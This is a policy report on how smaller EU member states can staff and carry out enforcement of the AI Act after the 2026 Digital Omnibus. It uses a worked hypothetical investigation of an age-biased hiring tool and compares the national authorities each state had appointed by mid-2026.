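# Can smaller EU states supervise AI under the AI Act?

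## What the AI Act asks of national authorities and what it leaves to Brussels

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers adopted it in 2024, and it has taken effect in stages since. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, so the rules for a hiring tool are the same in Malta as in Germany. National authorities, which each state has to appoint and pay for, do most of the enforcement. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the strictest requirements and moved some supervision to the European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels.

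Most duties in the Act fall on either a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that sells software for reading X-rays is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives both definitions. The Act also applies to a provider outside the EU, such as one in California, if it sells in the EU or if someone in the EU uses its system's output. The Act does not cover military and national security systems, systems made solely for scientific research, or people's private use of AI.

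### Bans, high-risk systems and transparency

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited AI practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Short of a ban, the Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. These are often called stand-alone systems. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. In both cases the provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical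 documentation and run a quality management system.

The provider of a stand-alone system on the list of high-risk uses may conclude that the system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database, and a national authority may demand to see the reasoning. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the registration requirement. Authorities will have to keep deciding which of these self-assessments to believe.

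Transparency duties are lighter. A chatbot's provider has to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video has to mark the output as artificial, and a deployer that publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. Providers and deployers of most other AI software have hardly any duties under the Act.

### Models and the systems built on them

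The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes these as models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different applications, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. A model is of little use to an employer or a bank until someone turns it into an AI system by adding an interface, instructions and perhaps a connection to the customer's records. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model rules apply whether a developer sells its model on its own or puts it inside its own product, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law.

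The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Suppose a company in Estonia licenses a model from an American developer and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The developer answers to the Commission for the model. National authorities supervise the ranking tool, in Estonia and wherever else the company sells it. If an employer in Latvia uses the tool, Latvian authorities supervise the employer's compliance with its own duties as a deployer.

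A small state does not have to supervise frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Providers of those classed as posing systemic risks, for instance to public security or democratic processes, must evaluate the models and assess those risks. Checking that work takes rare and expensive expertise, which the Act does not require small states such as Malta to have.

Malta does encounter products built on these models, however, and the line between model and product is much clearer in law than in an investigation. If the ranking tool marks down older applicants, the cause may be the Estonian company's design or the underlying model, and the national authority has direct power only over the system. When its work requires it, the authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider, under the provision reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article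 88*. The Estonian company can also complain to the Commission if it believes that the model's provider has broken the rules, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The Omnibus widened an exception to this split. The Commission supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

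### The national bodies

*Article 70*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended provision, requires every state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Each state must also name a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, other states and the Commission. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but according to Marcelin, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states by March 2026.

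A market surveillance authority deals with AI systems once they are on the market or in use. It can demand documents, evaluate a system, order corrections and impose fines. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may complain to the authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

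Even a very small state will usually need more than one supervisor, and someone to coordinate them, because the Act assigns several fields to bodies that already supervise them. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that checks medical devices also checks the AI in them, and the financial supervisor covers a bank's high-risk systems that are directly connected with its financial services. For high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, the state must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. States may depart from the default for products and finance if they ensure that the authorities coordinate.

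A notifying authority works at an earlier stage. It approves and monitors the outside organisations that check some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, but it never examines a system itself. These organisations become notified bodies once the authority has reported them to the Commission and the other states. Most systems that need such a check need it because they form part of a product, such as a medical device. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems can need one.

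Under the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, organisations that already certify products under several EU product laws may for now also assess the AI in those products, on certain conditions. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A notifying authority with several such organisations on its territory can expect applications to bunch up before that date. A member state with no such organisations must still have a notifying authority.

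The remaining national bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, protect fundamental rights and are usually older than the Act. The Act gives them access to the information that companies and authorities produce under it when they need it for their own cases, but it does not make them supervisors of AI. Since the Omnibus, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must supply what it holds and, if necessary, get the rest from the provider or deployer. They can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it. The change spares companies some duplicate requests, but a discrimination case at an equality body can now create work for the market surveillance authority.

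### The EU bodies

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and the systems that fall to Brussels. It is not an independent agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and wherever the text gives the AI Office a power, the power legally belongs to the Commission. (The AI Office of Ireland is a different body, and a national one.)

Member states coordinate in the AI Board, where each has one representative regardless of population. Marcelin describes the Board's tasks as advisory and coordinating, so it can help national authorities interpret the rules consistently but cannot take over a case from an authority that acts slowly.

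The Commission selects the independent experts who make up the scientific panel. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, but national market surveillance authorities can also ask for its help. They may have to pay a fee, which the Omnibus set at the rate the Commission itself pays. The last body, an advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics, has no supervisory role.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

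The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The dates below come from the amended text on EUR-Lex, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* matches it on the main milestones.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions; the duty to support AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with |
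| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies; deadline for states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the prohibitions, the literacy duty and the rules for models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
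| 2 August 2027 | Every state must have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

In December 2026, a national authority can act against a prohibited practice or a deepfake generator that does not mark its output. The bans are nearly two years old, but a review circulated by the Council of the EU noted that the rules on enforcing them apply only from August 2026. The authority cannot hold the provider of a CV-sorting tool to the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027.

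In the preamble to the Omnibus, Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and guidance, and the late "establishment of national competent authorities". The last reason amounts to an admission that a good part of the supervisory system did not exist when its work was due to begin. The Commission had wanted the rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and Council both rejected this more flexible arrangement and chose fixed dates, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Unless the Act is amended again, the high-risk rules will start on those dates whether or not a given state has its staff in place.

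Authorities will probably have fewer cases at first than the start dates would lead one to expect. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later identical units if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on sale before the rules started. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Software changes all the time, so before an authority can apply the high-risk rules to an older system, it has to establish whether an update amounted to a significant change.

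The Omnibus took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The next deadline that every state has to meet itself is for setting up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop or test AI systems under an authority's guidance. States may set one up jointly, which is one of the few obvious ways the Act gives small administrations to share the work.

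### Which states are small, and why size might matter

In this report, a smaller member state is one with about six million inhabitants or fewer. Twelve of the 27 qualify. Malta has about 570,000 people, Luxembourg 680,000 and Cyprus just under a million. Estonia has 1.4 million, Latvia 1.9 million, Slovenia 2.1 million, Lithuania 2.9 million and Croatia 3.9 million. Slovakia and Ireland have about 5.4 million each, Finland has 5.6 million and Denmark 6 million. Germany has more than 83 million, about twice as many as the twelve together.

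Small states have largely the same duties under the AI Act as large ones. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national responsibilities in the original text, the same for Malta as for Germany: 18 tasks in setting up the system, seven items of national law or secondary legislation, 55 categories of enforcement activity and eight tasks in evaluating the results. The Omnibus has since changed some of them, and the deadlines in the list are out of date. The total also gives each responsibility equal weight, whether it is founding an authority or making an optional request that the Commission update its guidelines.

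Many of the 55 enforcement categories consist of receiving submissions, such as a provider's warning that its system presents a risk, a deployer's report of a serious incident, or an application from an organisation that wants to become a notified body. A country with few companies and few users should receive fewer of these. But population is only a rough guide to the workload, because a small country can host very large companies and a product sold across the EU can cause problems in all 27 states at once.

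The minimum expertise a national authority needs does not shrink with the country's population. Article 70 requires permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, along with knowledge of the relevant standards and law. If ten people could just about cover all this (a number chosen only for illustration), Malta would need one such specialist for every 57,000 inhabitants, and Germany one for every 8 million or so. In practice Germany will need far more than ten because it will have more cases, but it can add staff as the cases come in. Malta has to find most of its ten before the first complaint arrives, from a much smaller pool and in competition with private employers.

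The Act lets states use the same bodies and staff for more than one task. One body may act as both notifying authority and market surveillance authority, provided that it stays independent and impartial, and a state can have its existing accreditation body assess applicants for notified-body status. Article 70 does not prevent one person from covering two or three of the required fields, if the state can find someone who knows them well enough.

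## What it takes to investigate one AI system

Suppose that in spring 2028 a software company in Riga sells a tool that scores CVs, and a Latvian supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. A 57-year-old with long shop experience applies and is rejected within minutes. She applies again without her graduation date and gets an interview. The procedure for investigating such a case comes from Articles 73 to 86 of the amended Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy) and would be much the same in any member state.

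The company launched the tool in January 2028, after the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems took effect. It licenses the tool's language model from an American developer. If the company had built the model itself, the AI Office would supervise the company, and the Latvian authority would supervise only the supermarket. For AI in a medical device, the authority would instead follow the procedure in device law, as long as that law protects people equally well.

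### How the case reaches the authority

The applicant can first ask the supermarket to explain its decision. Article 86 gives people this right when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The supermarket must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, though it may know little more than the tool's score.

She can then complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account and handle it under its own procedure. The article sets no deadline for a reply and gives her no right to a decision, so an understaffed authority can leave the complaint unanswered for a year without missing any deadline in the Act. An employee of the Riga company could also report the problem, and the EU's whistleblower law would protect them.

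Authorities have less time to act on incident reports. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU anti-discrimination law, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission immediately. Someone has to read these reports every week of the year, and if only one person does, the authority can miss the seven-day limit when that person takes two weeks' holiday.

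The authority will probably seldom learn of biased hiring this way. Rejected applicants do not see each other's results, and the provider cannot report a pattern it has not noticed. More often, the authority will start from a single complaint and have to look for the pattern itself.

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An ordinary complaint does not trigger this rule, so if the company updates its tool every week, the authority may test a different version from the one that rejected the applicant. The Omnibus gave the AI Office an express power to order companies to keep data and documents, on top of the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority. It gave national authorities no matching power, so they have to rely on national law or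 ask for copies quickly.

### When the provider says the tool is not high-risk

The authority first has to establish that the high-risk requirements cover the tool. It may find in the EU database that the company has registered the tool as not high-risk. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) lets a provider claim an exemption, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it is hard to claim for a tool that scores applicants on their work history. The company might reply that its tool only extracts dates and job titles, and that the supermarket's own software does the ranking.

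Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt the provider's classification must evaluate it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet all the requirements by a set deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the tool to avoid the requirements. To prove deliberate misclassification, the authority needs evidence of intent, such as internal messages. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under Article 80, so providers have little to deter them from optimistic self-assessments unless authorities check often.

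Authorities may check registrations without waiting for a complaint. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the database less useful for this. For systems whose providers claim an exemption, it deleted the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available from the registration form. Officials can still see which exemption a provider claims, but to learn why, they have to request the provider's written assessment and read it with someone who understands what the software does.

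An overstretched authority can easily postpone this work because nothing forces it to start. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents, so a company that has wrongly exempted its system from that category will not report them.

Formal faults take much less work to pursue. Article 83 covers a missing CE marking (the manufacturer's mark of conformity with EU rules), a missing or faulty declaration of conformity, a failure to register and missing technical documentation. One trained official can find these from a desk. The authority sets a deadline to fix them and, if the fault persists, restricts the system or takes it off the market. A small authority could close a fair number of cases this way, but a tool with complete paperwork can still mark down older applicants.

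### Documents, data and source code

The Latvian authority may well be the first outsider to examine the tool, because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems certify their own compliance (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*). Official checks come after launch and depend on technical documentation, testing and the instructions for use.

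Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the requirements and obligations in the Act. A small case can become a large one at this stage, because a complaint about age also leads to a review of the company's risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 79 sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

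Article 74 entitles the authority to full access to the documentation and the data sets that the company used to train, validate and test the system, remotely where appropriate. This access is limited to what the authority needs for its task. Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it.

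Writing a good request takes skill, because an official who does not know how such tools are built will either ask for everything, which gives the company's lawyers grounds to object, or ask for too little and have to write again. The data sets may also contain thousands of real CVs, and the authority needs a data protection lawyer and secure storage before it copies any of them. If it has neither, the case can stop even if the company is willing to cooperate.

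Source code is much harder for an authority to get than documentation and data sets, although the European Commission's summary of the authorities' powers lists all three together. The authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. An authority that cannot run such tests will struggle to show that they were insufficient. Even if it gets the code, the code may not explain the bias. If the bias comes from the language model, the cause lies in what the model learned in training, and the company's own code may contain little more than instructions to the model and a formula for the score.

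The authority must first make every appropriate effort to get information about the model. If it still cannot finish the investigation without this information, Article 75(3) allows it to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The authority has to know enough about language models to explain what information is missing and why it matters.

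### Testing for age bias

The obvious test is to give the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of age, such as the graduation year, and compare the scores. The authority can ask the company for access or obtain the tool as a customer would. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products, lets authorities acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act applies that law to AI systems and lets authorities use this power remotely.

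Real hiring records are also useful, because invented CVs may not resemble those of actual applicants. But the analysis needs many records. If the tool shortlists 30 percent of younger applicants and 25 percent of older ones, an analyst needs about 1,250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A Latvian supermarket chain may not have that many comparable applicants in a year. The tool's supplier may have enough across all its customers, provided it kept the records and the authority can lawfully combine them.

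Before it can turn a measured gap into a finding, the authority has to decide whether some legitimate feature of the job explains the gap, whether the company should have found it during its own checks, and which requirement of the Act the company broke. Technical standards will help where they exist. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so the authority has to explain why the tool falls short anyway.

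Discrimination is harder to assess, and it is unclear how far a market surveillance authority should go in assessing it. Lewis and colleagues say the Act leaves unresolved what role these authorities have in identifying breaches of fundamental rights, and how their powers fit with those of the bodies that already protect such rights. Article 79 requires the authority to inform those bodies and cooperate fully with them when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights. In Latvia, the authority would need to agree with the equality body on what the test results mean, which can take two small institutions months if neither has a statistician.

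An equality body may also ask the market surveillance authority, under Article 77(3), to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if documents are not enough to show whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. It may hire or borrow outside experts and laboratories, but its own staff still have to specify the tests and judge the results.

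### From the finding to the appeal

The authority can spend two years evaluating the tool, because the strict time limits apply only later in the procedure. If it finds that the tool breaks the Act, it must order the company without undue delay to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if EU product law sets a shorter limit. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets the company respond before the order is made, and normally gives it at least ten working days to do so.

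Three weeks may be enough to switch off a scoring feature but not to retrain a model and test it properly. Whatever the company changes, the authority has to repeat at least part of the test to check that the change worked, and the engineer who ran the first test may have moved to another case by then. Correcting a bias against one age group can also create a new gap elsewhere, for example between men and women with career breaks.

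If the company does not act adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the tool on the Latvian market, or have it withdrawn. It must also notify the Commission and the other states, which may object within three months. The notification must cover the supply chain, the nature of the breach and the risk, and the company's arguments, so the authority needs a well-kept case file. Under Article 82, the authority can also order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and the Commission then evaluates those measures.

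Whether to impose a fine is a separate decision. For breaches of a provider's duties, Article 99 caps the fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. If the Riga company has a turnover of €4 million, the most it can pay is €120,000. Each state writes its own penalty rules within these limits, including any warnings and other non-monetary measures, and in some legal systems a court imposes the fine.

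The company can challenge the order and the fine in the national courts. The authority then needs a lawyer to defend the procedure and an engineer to explain the test to judges. These are usually the people who ran the investigation, and their other cases must wait while they prepare for court. A larger authority can give the appeal to a legal department. The head of a very small one may reasonably settle for a voluntary correction, which could be a good result for future applicants but leaves no ruling to guide later cases.

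### The expertise Article 70(3) requires

The investigation uses nearly all the expertise that the Act requires authorities to have permanently available.

| Expertise in Article 70(3) | Its use in the Riga case |
|---|---|
| AI technologies | Designing the paired-CV test; separating the effects of the model from those of the company's scoring |
| Data and data computing | Handling the data sets; checking the statistics |
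| Personal data protection | Deciding which applicants' data the authority may copy, and when to delete it |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting the company's data and code; assessing the tool's resistance to attack |
| Fundamental rights | Interpreting the age gap with the equality body |
| Health and safety risks | Little here, but central to AI in medical devices or lifts |
| Existing standards and legal requirements | Comparing the file with technical standards; writing an order that will survive an appeal |

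An authority that hired consultants for each case and kept only administrators on its payroll would have trouble meeting this requirement. The authority also needs experience of running inspections and arguing in court, which the list does not mention. Some cases also require security clearance. When a police or immigration authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the documentation stays on its premises, and only market surveillance authority staff with the appropriate clearance may see it.

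Every year, states must assess whether their authorities have adequate expertise and resources, and every two years they must report to the Commission on staff and money. The next report is due by 2 August 2027, four months before the rules for tools like this one take effect. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which may make recommendations. This process should at least reveal a shortage, but recommendations don't provide the money to hire engineers.

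### Estimates of the staff needed

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with its original proposal for the Act, estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time posts, depending on the structures it already had. The Commission expected states to build on their existing market surveillance, but noted that supervisors would need enough technological expertise and resources.

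A state with a strong product safety agency might need few extra people for paperwork and coordination. But one additional post seems unlikely to cover the expertise that Article 70(3) requires, unless the existing agencies already employed people who understood machine learning. The estimate also predates parts of the final law, including the right to complain.

A cost table in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives the same range, plus five posts at EU level. The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave one version of this assessment a negative opinion. The table also puts the cost to a business of verifying one AI application at €3,000 to €7,500, and the cost of auditing a company's quality management at €1,000 to €2,000 a day. At those daily rates, verification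 would take 1.5 to 7.5 days.

An investigation like the one in Riga would take far longer than a verification, where the company pays for the work, wants it to succeed and supplies the file. A company under investigation may dispute the scope of every request, and the authority has to produce evidence that a court will accept.

### Why a small authority finishes so few cases

Some of an authority's work hardly depends on how many cases it has. Its officials attend meetings of the AI Board and of the Board's standing subgroups for market surveillance and for notified bodies. Market surveillance authorities report to the Commission each year, including on any use of prohibited practices. States must also offer training and advice to small companies and have a regulatory sandbox, and the same officials will do much of that work.

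Fixed duties can leave a small authority with disproportionately little time for investigations. In a hypothetical example, an authority with eight staff, each working 200 days a year, has 1,600 working days. If fixed duties take 900 of them and each case takes 150, it can finish four or five cases a year. An authority with sixty staff has 12,000 days. Even if its fixed duties take 1,200, it can finish 72 cases, about 15 times as many with 7.5 times the staff.

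The figure of 150 days per case is a guess, but the ratio between the two authorities does not depend on it. If a case took 300 days, both would finish half as many. The time that fixed duties take from the smaller authority does affect the ratio, so the table varies that time and keeps everything else the same.

| Fixed duties of the eight-person authority | Days left for cases | Cases finished a year | Cases at the sixty-person authority for each of these |
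|---|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 1,100 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 900 days | 700 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 1,300 days | 300 | 2 | 36 |

An authority with 900 days of fixed duties needs four and a half people to cover them before it can start its first case. An authority staffed near the bottom of the Commission's range of 1 to 25 posts would therefore finish no investigations unless other agencies took on the fixed duties.

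Counting total staff days also overstates what a small authority can do, because staff can't all do each other's jobs. If each case needs 60 days of a machine-learning engineer's time, and the authority has one engineer who works 200 days a year, that engineer can support only three cases a year, however many lawyers are free. If the engineer resigns, testing stops until the authority finds another.

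A small country's lighter caseload makes up for some of this. If the eight people served Latvia's 1.9 million inhabitants and the sixty served Germany's 83 million, the small authority would finish about 2.5 cases per million inhabitants, compared with about 0.9 for the large one. The lighter caseload helps much less if the Riga company sells its tool across the EU and defends it with a large legal team. A case that took 400 days would take more than half of the small authority's investigation time that year, compared with less than 4 percent of the large one's.

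## The authorities smaller states have appointed and the staff they have

Smaller states have been quicker than larger ones to appoint AI authorities. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps a table of national appointments. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, it listed nine states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority in place. Seven were smaller states: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. The other two, Hungary and Italy, were among the fifteen larger states.

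Of the other five smaller states, Luxembourg and Slovakia had draft laws, and Latvia had a ministry report recommending a structure. Estonia and Croatia had named no authorities. The table below follows the institute's account and lists the states from smallest population to largest. The last column shows the number of equality bodies, ombudsmen and similar institutions that each state has listed as protecting fundamental rights under the Act.

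| State | Market surveillance | Notifying authorities | Status, June 2026 | Rights bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Malta Digital Innovation Authority (lead); data protection commissioner | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Appointed | 10 |
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority (main) | Three bodies | Draft law | 3 |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | Appointed | 7 |
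| Estonia | None named | None named | Nothing decided | 3 |
| Latvia | 12 to 14 bodies; consumer protection agency as contact point | Economics ministry | Recommended in a report | 1 |
| Slovenia | Telecoms regulator and others | Five bodies | Appointed | 10 |
| Lithuania | Telecoms regulator | Innovation Agency | Appointed | 4 |
| Croatia | None named | None named | Nothing decided | 7 |
| Ireland | 15 bodies | Four bodies | Appointed | 9 |
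| Slovakia | Office for Digital Integrity; data protection office; justice ministry | Standards and metrology office | Draft law | 2 |
| Finland | Several existing bodies; transport and communications agency as contact point | Four bodies | Appointed | 10 |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government (coordinating); data protection authority; Court Administration | Agency for Digital Government | Appointed | 7 |

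The European Commission's list of contact points had eight entries in April 2026, six of them for small states. It marked the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as waiting for a final national decision, although the Slovenian law had taken effect five months earlier. The list had nothing for Malta, Denmark or Finland, all of which had appointed authorities under national law. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping of national authorities for the Irish research centre ADAPT, attributes such gaps to the time that formal notification takes, which is probably right.

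Denmark's place among the seven needs a larger qualification, because the law it passed in 2025 evidently did not settle who would supervise the AI Act's transparency rules. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission announced the next day, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that its AI Office and the national authorities had begun enforcement. On 6 August the Danish ministry responsible for digital affairs said that it was still working on who would supervise the rules, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. The previous government's bill would have settled the matter, but it lapsed with the election in March, and the ministry expected to bring it back in the next parliamentary year.

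Both sides of the debate in Denmark complained. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that anyone who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain about it. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the employers' organisation Danish Industry said companies could not put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority to advise them. Denmark is the largest and one of the richest of the twelve, so a shortage of people is unlikely to be the explanation.

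### Whether the Commission punishes delay

The Commission has said it may open an infringement procedure against a state that missed the deadline. This is a formal process that starts with a letter and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission does not appear to have opened one over AI Act authorities by late November 2026. In a letter on the website of epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, 31 organisations had urged it to act, complaining that "almost no Member State" had met its obligations.

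The Commission has also used the procedure against states that failed to appoint or report authorities under other laws. Agence Europe reported that it sent letters to 18 states that had not appointed a body to implement the Data Governance Act, an EU law on sharing data that has applied since September 2023. Seven of the 18 were smaller states, including Cyprus, Malta and Slovenia, which all appointed their AI authorities early. In November 2026 the Commission wrote to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland about missing or unreported authorities under the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline for appointing them was 30 December 2023.

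The Commission took almost three years to send the deforestation letters. At the same pace, a state without an AI authority would get its first letter in mid-2028, about six months after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect, and would then have two months to reply. The comparison is rough because the Commission can choose its priorities and the EU had also postponed the main duties in the deforestation law. Still, governments that are slow to appoint an AI authority have so far had little reason to fear action from the Commission.

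Malta's record under the two laws also shows why an early appointment should not be given too much weight. The same government that hurried to appoint an AI supervisor was years late in appointing one for the deforestation law. Malta wants to be known for AI. In his foreword to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, calls the country "a pioneer in trustworthy AI". The report also describes Malta as the first member state to publish legislation fully implementing the Act, whereas the Future of Life Institute credits Italy with the first national law.

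### What an appointment proves

A government can appoint an AI authority without first hiring anyone, by adding to the duties of an existing agency. All 27 states have listed their rights bodies, for example, because they only had to name institutions that already existed.

Small states may also have found it easier to appoint authorities for reasons unrelated to AI. They tend to have fewer agencies that want the job or want to avoid it. Germany's cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that gives the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks. The bill then had to go through both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, a chamber representing the federal states that has no equivalent in Cyprus.

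The Future of Life Institute gave Spain only "partial clarity" in June because Spain's notifying authority was still a proposal. But Spain set up a separate agency for supervising AI in 2023, before the Act became law, and has had three years to staff it. Cyprus counts as finished because it gave all the roles to its communications regulator. The table is therefore a poor guide to which of the two could run the paired-CV test on a hiring tool today.

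Ireland's authorities also lacked the power to impose penalties at first. Ireland appointed its 15 market surveillance authorities through a regulation in 2025, but the rules on penalties and the power to impose them came with the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*. The president signed that law on 21 July, twelve days before enforcement of the AI Act began, so the gap did no harm. The department expected to need another law in the autumn to take account of the Digital Omnibus.

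### One body or fifteen

Of the 30 countries in the ADAPT mapping (the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Cabas Arráiz classes 67 percent as having spread supervision over existing sector authorities and about 27 percent as having concentrated it in one main body. The categories are loose. Malta and Estonia both count as centralised, although Malta has two market surveillance authorities and Estonia had appointed none by June. The mapping also lists only 41 market surveillance authorities in total, which looks too low given that Ireland alone has 15. It is better evidence that states generally prefer to use existing authorities than of how many authorities there are.

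Cyprus has the simplest arrangement. Its Commissioner of Communications approves certification bodies, supervises AI systems and represents the country in Brussels. Someone with a complaint about a hiring tool has one office to write to, so nobody spends time deciding which authority is responsible. The office can also use the same engineer for different cases. For a country of just under a million people, this arrangement probably makes the best use of a few specialists.

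An office that regulates phone networks does not know how to judge whether an insulin pump is safe, so it will have to rely on medical device inspectors. This restores some of the work that having a single office was supposed to save. If a certified product turned out to be dangerous, the commissioner would have to investigate a system checked by an organisation that the same office had approved, and might be slow to conclude that the approval was a mistake.

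A single office must handle everything that comes in. Cyprus's office may receive requests for companies' documents from any of the seven rights bodies the country has listed, on top of complaints and incident reports. Latvia has listed one rights body, the Ombudsman, and may end up with a dozen or more authorities to answer its requests.

Malta has divided the work between two bodies. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority leads, approves certifiers and acts as the contact point, and the Information and Data Protection Commissioner is also a market surveillance authority. The law requires a supervisor with a data protection authority's independence for policing and the other sensitive fields, and Malta already had one in the commissioner. But each body needs someone who can read a technical file, unless one lends its specialist to the other, and a country of 570,000 people may not find two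 good specialists.

Lithuania and Slovenia rely on their telecoms regulators. This is sensible for a small administration, because these regulators already employ engineers and lawyers, have argued with large companies in court, and are required by EU telecoms law to be independent of the companies and largely of the government. They have good investigators, but experience with radio frequencies and broadband prices does not prepare staff to test a language model for age bias, so they have to find or train AI specialists.

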